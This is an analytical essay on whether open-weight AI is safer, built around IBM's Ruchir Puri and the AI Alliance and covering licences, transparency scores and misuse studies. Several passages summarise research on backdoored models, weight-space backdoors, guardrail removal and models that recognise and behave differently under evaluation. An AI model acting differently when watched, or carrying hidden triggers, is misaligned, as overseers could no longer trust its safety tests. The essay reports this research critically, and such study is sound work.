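# Ruchir Puri and the AI Alliance's argument that open AI development is safer

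## Ruchir Puri, the AI Alliance and the meanings of "open"

Ruchir Puri is the chief scientist of IBM Research, part of the American technology company IBM. He argues that openness and joint oversight make AI safe, and that a few companies asking for trust cannot. The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Facebook's owner Meta launched in December 2023, defends open science and open models on similar grounds. Open science means publishing methods, data and results so that others can check and build on them. An open model is harder to define, but at the least, anyone can download its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so outsiders can use these closed models only through a service that the developer controls.

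### Puri and "artificial useful intelligence"

Puri's background is in engineering. He was chief technology officer and chief architect of Watson, IBM's AI business, from 2016 to 2019, according to his official IBM Research biography, *Ruchir Puri*. He is also an IBM vice president and has more than 70 US patents.

In interviews, Puri has argued that most businesses are wrong to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system with the full range of human mental abilities. He prefers "artificial useful intelligence" (AUI), meaning narrower tools that help a specialist with a particular job at a price the employer can afford. On Wilser's podcast episode *Introducing "AUI"*, he treated usefulness as a matter of both quality and cost, and argued for small language models.

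The cost side of this argument rests partly on energy use. Puri told Rubio-Licht in *AGI might have an efficiency problem* that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single board of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws 1,200 watts and a large model needs tens or hundreds of boards. By these figures, a large model draws roughly a thousand times as much power as a brain. The comparison is loose, since a cluster of chips can answer many people at once and a brain works for one person. Puri grants that AGI research drives progress that benefits smaller models, but he objects to using its products for tasks like writing an email. Asked about the risks of pursuing AGI, he spoke of biased training data and the need for guardrails, meaning the training, filters and rules that stop a model from producing harmful or wrong output.

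His interest in openness also begins with small models. Many organisations can afford to run and retrain them, so a company can take a free, open base model and add its own data. In *The Intersection of Open Source and AI*, a 2024 conversation with the software analyst firm RedMonk, Puri said that the real value lies in this enterprise data, and that the finished model then belongs privately to the company. This suits IBM, which earns money by helping companies use AI and can do so with anybody's model. It also sells closed models. In August 2026, IBM (2026) announced a partnership to build OpenAI's models into its consulting division's platform.

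### How the AI Alliance began

IBM and Meta announced the AI Alliance on December 5, 2023, with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. These included the chip makers AMD and Intel, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, NASA, the physics laboratory CERN and many universities. At launch, the Alliance said it would develop benchmarks and a catalogue of vetted safety tools, support open models (particularly multilingual and scientific ones), and improve the software that lets AI run on different makers' chips. It also promised to train people, inform policymakers, and encourage safe open development, partly through events.

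The companies with the best-known models, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were missing from the list of members, as Lazzaro (2023) noted in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* reported that Microsoft was missing too. Darío Gil, then IBM's director of research, complained to Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, that a very small number of institutions had dominated a year of public discussion about AI. He answered "You know who" when asked which ones he meant.

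Gil made the case more fully in an article published the same day, *The future of AI is too important* (Gil, 2023). He began with the four days in November 2023 between OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and his return. Gil argued that everyone has a stake in how AI develops because it will change everyone's life. Universities, science agencies and industrial laboratories had built the field over decades, but he believed a few companies with "a closed, proprietary vision" were now close to controlling it. He saw OpenAI's turmoil as a glimpse of where that would lead. In his view, governance and safety could improve only through an open community that exchanges ideas and collaborates on decisions.

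Most of the safety argument depends on that last step, but Gil gives no evidence for it, such as a case in which outsiders found and fixed a fault that a closed laboratory had missed. The OpenAI episode is not such a case, because the dispute was over who should run the company, and publishing the weights would not have settled it. The episode does support the narrower point that the public takes a risk when it depends on a company whose leadership can change over a weekend.

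Meta's commitment was looser than Gil's. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said in the AI Alliance announcement that AI is better when developed openly, but added that the shared tools would help "whether models are shared openly or not", which did not commit Meta to keep releasing models.

### Its present form, and Puri's place in it

The AI Alliance had 117 member organisations in 22 countries by September 2024, according to Annunziata's *Open Source AI* (2024), and now has more than 200. In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two non-profits, a research and education body structured as a charity (a 501(c)(3) in American tax law) and a trade association (a 501(c)(6)). The Alliance called the charity "registered" at the time, but the foot of its *Blogs* page, which carries posts from as late as September 2026, states that the application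 for tax-exempt status is still pending.

Organisations join the charity for free but pay dues to the association. The AI Alliance tells prospective members that the dues will fund policy work, including briefings for Congress and the administration. It warns them of "a major threat" that regulation could block open models, and describes the other side as well organised and well funded. The Alliance is therefore a lobby as well as a research network, which matters when weighing what it publishes. For 2026, the charity and the association share a target of more than $100 million in funding for open data, models and agents. Their largest joint effort, Project Tapestry, is meant to lay a common foundation for open AI.

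The founders, IBM and Meta, remain members of the AI Alliance but have become less visible in its leadership. Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, was to co-chair both boards with someone from Meta. An early version of the Alliance's *Leadership* page marked Meta's seats "To be announced". A later version listed Annunziata as chairman and no one from Meta. The newest version lists five directors for the charity, none of them from either company. The best known is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who has left Meta and is the Alliance's chief science advisor.

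Puri is on none of these lists, and there is no known talk in which he discusses the Alliance by name. Other IBM employees have spoken for it. One of them, Dave Nielsen, said on Intel's podcast episode *What is the AI Alliance?* that openness is "a great way" to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy. Puri holds a similar view, but there is no evidence that he helped shape the Alliance's position or that it speaks for him.

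The Open Secure AI Alliance has a similar name but is separate from the AI Alliance. Nvidia launched it in July 2026 to build open tools for defence, with IBM, Microsoft and Dell among its members, as Sweezy (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*.

### What a developer can release

People write ordinary software as source code, and a computer builds the running program from it. Anyone with the source code can read it, change it and rebuild the program. Wampler (2024) says in *AI in the Open*, a set of slides for the Alliance, that AI is only partly like other software. Developers write the code that prepares the data and runs the training. Training then produces the weights, which nobody writes or can read the way a programmer reads source code. A developer can release some of these parts without releasing the rest.

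Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service, by sending in text and reading the replies. This is enough to find many bad answers. But the developer can filter requests and can change or withdraw the model, so a test that fails in March may be impossible to repeat in June.

Anyone who has the weights can do much more, including running the model privately, keeping a fixed copy, and examining its internal calculations as it runs. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, can adapt the model to a hospital's records or a programming language. It can also remove the guardrails, and the developer cannot recall a copy once someone has downloaded it. A model whose weights are public is called an open-weight model, whatever else its developer withholds.

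Training code shows how the developer filtered the data and ran the training. With the data itself, outsiders can look for private information, bias, or test questions that would inflate the model's scores. With both, and enough computing power, another laboratory could try to repeat the training. Many developers instead publish only a description of the data, which is useful, but readers have to take it on trust.

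A licence is a legal permission that comes with the files. A company can put weights on the internet and still restrict who may use them or for what purposes.

"Open-source AI" should mean a generous combination of all these, but people disagree about the exact mixture. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires the complete code used to train and run a system. A contributor to its forum quotes the passage containing this requirement in *IBM's Granite and contributions to LF AI & Data*. If the developer cannot share the data, the Initiative accepts detailed information about it instead, which some open-source advocates consider too lenient. The Alliance started without a definition. Sriram Raghavan, IBM's vice president for AI research, told Lazzaro that there were degrees of openness and that he wanted a working group to clarify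 them.

Even a complete release lacks a way to send improvements back, which open-source programmers take for granted. Thousands of people fine-tune public models, but their separate versions do not combine easily. Matt Hicks, the chief executive of IBM's subsidiary Red Hat, raised this problem in the RedMonk conversation, in which Puri also took part. Their companies responded with InstructLab, a system that takes a handful of examples of a skill from a contributor and automatically trains the model on that skill. IBM Research's *The future of AI is open* reported that a team had used InstructLab to add skills in the old business language COBOL within a week, with better results than earlier tuning that took nine months. Contributors do not need their own data centre, but they do need Red Hat and IBM, which offered to do the expensive computing and build the contributions into a shared model.

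### Puri's licence test

In the same conversation, at IBM's Think conference in May 2024, Puri told RedMonk that there were many versions of "open models", and that a model with "a boutique license" is "not really open". By his standard, a truly open model carries a well-known licence that its developer does not own, such as Apache 2. That licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the work, provided they keep the required notices. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that IBM had just released a family of Granite models with between 3 and 34 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) under the Apache licence.

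The test matters in practice because a company that writes its own licence can include conditions that protect its business, and every user then has to work out what those conditions permit. Meta, for example, wrote the licence for its Llama models. The licence forbids a list of uses and requires any firm that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for permission. The few companies that large are Meta's competitors. In a 2023 paper that Lazzaro quotes, researchers called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest".

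| | Typical closed model | Meta's Llama | IBM's Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | General description | Detailed documentation |
| Code | No | Code to run the model | Code to run the model, and tools for preparing data |
| Licence | Terms of service | Meta's own | Apache 2.0 |

Puri, IBM's chief scientist, mentioned Llama only in passing and did not say that it fails his standard for openness. But Meta releases Llama under its own licence, which strongly implies that Meta's best-known models are not really open by that standard. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta founded, named Llama 2 among the "most used open models" in its launch announcement.

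Granite passes, and IBM has kept to the same licence since. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* page lists the document-reading models IBM released in autumn 2026 under Apache 2.0. IBM also publishes detailed documentation of Granite's training data, according to All Things Open. It is less clear whether this satisfies the Open Source Initiative's fuller definition. The contributor who raised the question on the Initiative's forum found IBM's documentation encouraging and asked what others thought.

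Puri's test concerns legal freedom, so a model released under Apache 2 would pass even if its developer disclosed nothing about its data. He praised Granite's transparency about data as an additional merit. For a company building a product, the licence may well be the deciding factor. Someone trying to find out whether a model is dangerous needs the weights first, then the data and the code, and Llama's weights are as available as Granite's.

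## Whether openness makes AI easier to check and correct

Puri made his fullest case for openness in February 2025, at the end of a podcast interview with Ian Krietzberg of The Deep View, an AI newsletter. Krietzberg had asked about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Puri answered that technologies do not become safe by "hiding them behind a wall", and he presented this as IBM's position as well as his own. His answer contains five claims:

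1. A developer that keeps its methods and data secret is asking everyone else to take the safety of its models on trust.
2. Disclosure lets other people audit AI systems and improve them.
3. It is dangerous for a few companies or governments to control the technology and shut others out.
4. Openness is "necessary but not sufficient". Governments, industry and universities must also work together on guardrails, on tools for containing bias and on ways to audit AI systems.
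5. AI is nowhere near posing an existential risk.

Puri gave little support for the claim that openness leads to faults being found and fixed. He said AI had progressed quickly because researchers built on each other's open work, and he welcomed the recent release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. These are reasons to think that openness speeds up innovation, which is a separate claim.

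### The comparison with open-source software

Rob Thomas, who runs IBM's software business, supplied some of the missing reasoning in *Open Source, After Mythos* (2026). He was responding to Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected defenders. Thomas argued that a company can reasonably keep a product closed until banks, governments and other software depend on it. After that, he argued, no single company can foresee every way it might fail, and security improves "more often through scrutiny than through concealment". He took this lesson from open-source software and applied it to AI models.

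Open weights only partly support the way open-source software projects find and fix mistakes. In those projects, someone reads the source code, notices a mistake and writes a correction. The maintainers check the correction and publish a new version, which users then install.

The first difficulty is that nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. Researchers have made some progress on narrow problems, such as detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger phrase. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fixed a statistical rule in advance and applied it to the weights of two small models without running them. The rule picked out a word or word fragment from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Earlier published methods for recovering a trigger all had to run the model. Khilar's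 result is a success for inspection, but it covers only one kind of fault, in models with a few hundred million parameters.

AI models are also harder to correct than ordinary software. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied open-weight models whose Chinese developers had trained them to suppress facts about subjects like the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answered correctly, so they evidently knew the facts. The researchers wrote a test of 90 questions, checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts, and tried a range of ways to make the models honest. Several helped a good deal, but "no technique fully eliminates false responses". Retraining a model changes how often it misbehaves, so developers have to keep testing it, whereas a programmer who replaces a faulty line of code can often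 be confident that the fault is gone.

The correction then has to reach users. The developer of a closed model can update it for everyone at once, but downloaded copies of an open-weight model stay as they were. Ordinary open-source software has the same weakness, because many companies run old versions for years. The comparison with software therefore counts against openness on this point.

Scrutiny has also worked less well for software than Thomas's essay implies, since serious flaws have remained in code that anyone could read. In May 2026, IBM and Red Hat announced Project Lightwell, a commitment of $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to securing open-source software. According to TechIntelPro, the companies cited Anthropic's report that its Mythos Preview model had identified nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software.

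IBM's remedy for flaws in open software, Lightwell, depends partly on closed models and restricted membership. Lightwell is a clearinghouse that tests and distributes fixes. Red Hat sends the fixes back to the open projects, so people who are not customers can benefit too, but Lightwell's premier service admits only approved organisations and began with financial firms. IBM also announced in June that Lightwell would use OpenAI's models, among others, to review and repair code.

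Red Hat's Matt Hicks thinks that open source will come out stronger. He told Millward (2026), in *Red Hat CEO Matt Hicks*, that "transparency drives hygiene" because maintainers have to improve their habits when anyone can see and exploit a flaw. He also conceded that programmers have to change their old habit of describing a newly found flaw in public and relying on "1,000 eyes" to deal with it. This was fairly safe when attacks were difficult to write, but AI can now write many of them. Hicks wants smaller trusted circles to prepare the patch first, with fuller disclosure afterwards.

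He has a fair point that closed software has flaws too and that outsiders cannot search it in the same way. The 3,900 flaws show that the right to inspect something achieves little until somebody has the time, skill or computing power to use it, though they do not show that open code is worse. Lightwell offered more than 7,500 patches within weeks of its release to clients, but this took a very large company's money. That fits Puri's view that openness is not sufficient, and Thomas's description of good practice, which includes "serious governance" and "active maintenance" as well as openness. Neither has named an equivalent for model weights, where a patch is much less certain to work.

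### What outsiders have learned from open weights

Even so, researchers can do far more with weights than with a service that only returns text. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) identifies several problems with studying closed models. The models change or disappear. On a test of recognising prime numbers, for example, the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from June 2023 performed very differently from those of three months earlier, with changes as large as 60%. OpenAI has withdrawn those versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test on them. A closed service may also add hidden instructions, filters and search tools to the model, so outsiders cannot tell which part produced an answer. And it usually hides the probabilities the model assigned to other possible answers, which a hospital,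 for example, might want when judging how much confidence to place in a diagnosis.

This supports Puri's claim about trust. A closed developer can publish test results, but outsiders often cannot confirm them or check that they still apply. According to Michaelov and colleagues, open weights solve this problem for tests of how a model behaves. Explaining why it behaves that way may also require the training data or code.

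CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 250 publications that had needed model weights and more than 130 that had used closed models, and sorted the ways researchers used the models into eight types. Five of them, including compressing a model and extending its general training, were possible only with the weights. Fine-tuning and studying a model's internal workings mostly needed them. The eighth, prompting, means sending inputs and studying the outputs. It works with either kind of model and includes a lot of safety testing, so closed access is still useful. Because CSET chose the first group of papers for their need of weights, the survey doesn't measure how often AI research in general needs them.

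Access to a model's weights matters most when its answers are a poor guide to what is happening inside it. A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use, and a model that recognises tests might behave differently. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs that models recognise tests in six open-weight models with between 7 and 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and averaged the difference between the two prompts across the pairs. This gave a direction from "test" to "real use", and they could score any new prompt by how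 far its activations lay along it.

They then tried this score on real conversations and on questions from a benchmark that measures honesty. At each model's best layer, the score separated the two with an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that, given one prompt of each kind, it put them in the right order more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the models rarely mentioned being tested. Another AI system judged 3,000 replies from each model and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them. When the researchers pushed several models' activations towards the "test" end during writing, those models mentioned being tested more often, which suggests that the direction has some influence on what they write.

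An outsider who saw only the replies would probably have concluded that these models almost never notice a test. The evidence is still limited. An AUROC of 0.7 is modest, and it may partly reflect differences in subject and style between real conversations and honesty questions. The internal signal also failed to predict which replies would mention a test, and a model that talks about being tested is not necessarily behaving better because of it. But *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) also found a gap between internal signals and outward behaviour. It compared 11 models and found that the internal signal was generally stronger. In a small Llama model, the signal reached an AUROC of 0.873, while the model's own answers were near chance.

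The same problem affects the most capable models. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one of them for misaligned behaviour because the model's output so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

Outsiders can do this kind of work without public weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes how a developer can let evaluators examine a model's internals through a special interface or on its own premises, so that the weights never leave its servers. A chosen auditor could then see nearly everything that a downloader sees. But the developer still chooses the auditors, and the public has to trust that it chose well and let them speak freely. With open weights, researchers do not need anyone's permission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that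 this widens the pool of people who can study a model and test it for vulnerabilities.

Their findings may also apply to closed models, since the best open models are only about four months behind, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). But the six models that Heidari and colleagues studied were much smaller than the leading open ones, so larger models may not work in exactly the same way.

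### Released weights are not the same as disclosure

In the interview, Puri criticized developers who will not say what they are doing or where their data comes from. A developer can publish a model's weights without disclosing either.

The best measure of the difference is an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their main model. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself and its release, and 36 its use and effects. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then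 contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

| Company | Model | Weights public? | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 66 |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | 26 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | No | 14 |

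The average score was 41, according to the web page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The five companies with open weights scored higher on average than the eight without, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models were much more influential, all disclosed less than OpenAI. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) noted that Meta had scored 60 a year earlier, although the researchers had made the criteria stricter since then.

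DeepSeek's score is awkward for Puri, who had presented R1 as a victory for openness. Outsiders can run R1 and examine its internals, and Casademunt and colleagues confirmed their results about censorship on it and other models. But DeepSeek earned only one of the index's five points for describing the properties of its training data, and one of the five for disclosing risks. By the standard Puri set in the same answer, outsiders still had to take a good deal on trust.

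IBM comes much closer to meeting that standard. It was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one to give outside parties such as auditors access to the data. This shows that a commercial developer can disclose nearly everything the index covers. Disclosure may be easier for IBM than for some others, because a company spending far more to stay ahead of its rivals has more to lose by explaining its methods. IBM told the researchers that it had spent about $10 million on its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model, and the developers of the models that probably took the most computing power to train disclosed the least.

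The index also measures disclosure, not safety, so a company can earn a point for publishing its risk tests even if the results are alarming. Because the researchers score only companies, they leave out non-profit developers, some of which release much more than weights. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, publishes versions of its Olmo models from several stages of training. Heidari and colleagues needed these earlier versions, as well as the finished weights, to show that the internal signal of being tested was already present before fine-tuning and grew stronger during its first stage.

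In *Open Source Wins*, David Cox, IBM Research's vice president for AI models, similarly criticises "so-called open models" whose developers released the weights but revealed nothing about their training data. He warns that somebody could poison a model by training it on compromised data, and argues that genuinely open development solves this because everyone knows what the data was. This is too optimistic, because outsiders can search published data but still have to recognise the poison in it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) demonstrated that an attacker can also alter the weights after training, which no description of the data would reveal.

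### IBM's commercial interest

A sceptic might say that IBM praises openness because it makes money from it, and Thomas more or less says so himself. He argues in his essay that open foundations push competition "up the stack" rather than destroying value. Companies then compete on putting the technology to work, making it reliable and knowing the customer's field, which is what IBM sells. A customer who gets the model for free has more money left for these services, and companies that depend on selling access to a model lose some of their advantage.

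Open models have plenty of business to win from closed ones. Closed models accounted for almost 80% of use and 96% of revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between May and September 2025, according to MIT Sloan. The same study found that open models routinely reach at least 90% of closed models' performance, at up to 84% lower cost, ITPro reported. IBM has also found a market in the weaknesses of open software. It told investors that Lightwell helps open up a market worth billions of dollars.

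IBM's interest in promoting openness does not make the argument wrong. Companies that sell access to closed models have an equally strong interest in persuading people that openness is dangerous, so dismissing interested parties would rule out most of the industry. More importantly, the main factual claims do not depend on IBM's word. Heidari and colleagues' examination of six models did not rely on IBM's sincerity, and the university researchers scored IBM against the same indicators as its rivals.

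The motive is a good reason to look for what IBM leaves out. In his essay, Thomas does not mention the problem of recalling a flawed model, and he moves quickly from code to models as if people could inspect both in the same way. His conclusion that openness is "no longer a debate" goes well beyond the evidence he gives.

Commercial interest can also improve disclosure. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies selling mainly to other businesses are more open about their models because their customers take on some of the risk and want to know what they are buying. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, but so does Amazon, which scored 39.

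## Whether released weights make misuse harder to prevent

Puri relies on guardrails and joint oversight to prevent misuse, since openness alone cannot. These may not be enough when the person running the model wants to cause harm.

### The guardrails Puri has in mind

Puri described IBM's guardrails in most detail in Foreign Press USA's *Foreign Press in Conversation with IBM Chief Scientist Dr. Ruchir Puri*. IBM has built "guardian" systems that monitor a model for bias, profanity and drift, meaning a gradual change in its behaviour once a company is using it. Customers can add their own rules. IBM is also trying to make its models flag questions they cannot answer, and give the same answer when someone rewords a question. Puri conceded that customers still have to combine several separate tools to get all of this.

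Puri thinks nobody can define responsible AI for everyone, so customers write their own rules. "What is responsible in one use case is irresponsible in another," he said. For example, a hospital pharmacist may need a model that will discuss lethal doses, while a school would want its homework helper to refuse.

Puri is more cautious about agents, AI systems that use other software to carry out a task in many steps. If an agent gets each step right 94% of the time, the figure he used with The Deep View, and the errors are independent, it will get ten steps in a row right about 54% of the time and twenty about 29%. He therefore wants a check built into the process, such as a fixed rule or a program that rejects faulty code, to catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. He told Foreign Press USA that "we are not there yet at all" on governing agents that work with other agents.

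This is sensible advice for a bank or an insurer, which loses money and customers when its AI misbehaves. But all of these guardrails are tools for whoever runs the model. Someone planning a crime has no reason to turn on a guardian system, and would also get to decide what counts as responsible if that decision is left to users.

### Why critics worry about releasing weights

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an influential early case against openly releasing the most powerful models in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. They accepted that openness had done much good, but argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. For those, they recommended sharing the benefits in other ways, such as giving researchers supervised access.

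People who download a model can remove its guardrails. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* says this takes minimal effort and that thousands of versions without guardrails already circulate. A separate guardian system is even easier to avoid because the user can leave it out.

The developer also cannot see or control what people do with copies that run on other computers. A closed developer can look for suspicious patterns, close accounts and change how its service responds. Anthropic's Fable 5, for instance, passes requests on risky subjects to an older and weaker model, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

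The developer also cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. If researchers later discover a dangerous ability, a closed developer can withdraw the model the same day, but an open developer can only publish a warning, which also alerts criminals to the ability.

Finally, how much harm one malicious user can do depends on the type of misuse. With spam or petty fraud, the damage grows with the number of offenders, so a model that ten million people use well and a hundred use badly is probably worth having. But one person who used a model to cause a pandemic could do enough harm to outweigh everyone else's benefit.

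The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, supports the first three steps. In its summary, the policy institute IISD highlighted the report's conclusion that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace.

Closed models have weak guardrails too. In tests described in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But a closed developer, unlike one that has released its weights, has a chance to notice the earlier attempts. Closed access helps by making misuse slower and riskier for the attacker, but it does not rule misuse out.

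### Marginal risk and the Alliance's reply

Defenders of open models answered that critics should measure how much danger a release adds. A model that repeats instructions already in a library, for example, adds little. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed this reply in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that anyone warning about open models should identify a specific threat, work out how serious it already is and how well existing defences cope, and then show how much risk the open model adds. They called this added risk the marginal risk, and when they reviewed earlier studies of misuse, they found too little evidence to say how large it was. That finding gives neither side much support, because weak evidence that open models are dangerous does not show that they are safe.

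The AI Alliance adopted the idea of judging models by their marginal risk. In 2024, it asked the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to take this approach in its draft guidance for developers on preventing misuse, and cited Kapoor's paper on the benefits of openness. This was the Alliance's fullest reply to the charge that open models are dangerous. It had already made a similar request to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the Alliance asked that regulation follow independent research into reliable ways of assessing marginal risk.

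NIST had recommended that developers be able to monitor a model's use, moderate its behaviour and withdraw access to it. The AI Alliance objected that this was "inconsistent with the very nature of open foundation models" and wrote that developers "cannot control how others may choose to use or modify their work". The Alliance and its critics therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about who should deal with the consequences.

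The Alliance wants developers and the companies that deploy their models to share responsibility for safety. In its comment, it argues that summarising a restaurant's lunch options is the same technical task as summarising a terrorist organisation's threats, but the risks are very different. Because the original developer cannot foresee every use, the Alliance argues, the company that deploys the model is often in a better position to manage those risks. The AI Alliance's *Open Innovation Principles for AI* also makes safety the responsibility of everyone in the supply chain. Puri's view that customers should set their own guardrails is consistent with this.

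This answer works well for accidents and careless products. It fails when the supply chain consists only of a developer and a criminal who has downloaded the weights, because there is no responsible company between them. The Alliance asked developers to take several steps before and after release: attack their own models to find weaknesses, retrain them accordingly, publish safety tools and user guides, reward people who report flaws, and collect complaints about harmful output. The work before release could reveal a danger in time to cancel the release. The other steps depend largely on people who want to help, and someone using a model for harm will not report it. The Alliance conceded that finding out about misuse of an open model might mean reading news stories and social media.

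Anthony Annunziata, then co-chair of the Alliance's steering committee, was blunter in his 2024 conference slides. He listed "Open source AI is dangerous and closed models are safe" among five early predictions and answered "No." That answer is easy to defend because the prediction combines two claims, so even a critic who thinks open models are dangerous can reject it on the grounds that closed models are not safe. The slide's sources are mostly about business adoption and provide little evidence on whether open models are dangerous.

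Marginal risk is still the right measure for a single release, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that each of ten new open models makes a certain attack 5% easier than the one before. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet after the tenth release the attack is 63% easier than it was before the first. A fair test would compare a new model with the world before any such models existed, as well as with the most recent competing model.

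### What the experiments found

The best direct evidence about biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt, without coaching, five tasks that together modelled a method used in virus research. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

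The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the people who had them (5.2%) completed the core of the work, compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few completions, the trial could not have detected a modest effect on this measure. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

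Hong and colleagues used closed models, but in versions without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The trial therefore approximates what a beginner could do with an equally capable open-weight model after removing its guardrails. In mid-2025, that was probably not much more than a beginner could do with a search engine. The trial doesn't show how much trained biologists would gain, which might be more because they already have the practical skills that beginners lacked. It is also limited evidence about the models of December 2026, which are far more capable.

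Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous the larger one could become, assuming that somebody would retrain it for harm. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues describe retraining the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then comparing it with other models. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" danger level in both fields. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open models.

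This was the right version of the model to test, because a determined downloader can remove the original guardrails. The results are less reassuring than the method, because the tests were written or simulated, with no laboratory work, the company that ran them has an interest in the answer, and better open models have long since overtaken the one tested. The comparison with other open models also has the baseline problem.

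Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried to build a guardrail that a downloader could not easily remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), they filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models therefore never learned the kind of material that most guardrails only teach a model to withhold. They resisted up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of further training on the missing material. Their resistance was more than ten times that of earlier safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

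The protection has a large gap, because the model could still use the missing information if a user supplied it in a prompt or connected the model to a search tool. The models were also small, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing information from ordinary biology. Filtering seems even less promising for preventing hacking, because repairing a software flaw takes nearly the same knowledge as exploiting it.

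*Deep Ignorance* nonetheless offers the most useful addition to Puri's proposals, because the developer filters the training data before release and users cannot undo that by changing a setting. Filtering also gives his demand for disclosure a practical purpose, since outsiders could check whether the filter had worked if a developer published its filtered data.

### How soon open models catch up

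Closed developers can keep a dangerous ability behind their guardrails only until an open model acquires it. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, measured this delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open model, he counted the time from when a public closed model first scored at least as high on a combined index of tests to when the open model's weights came out.

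| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights released | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

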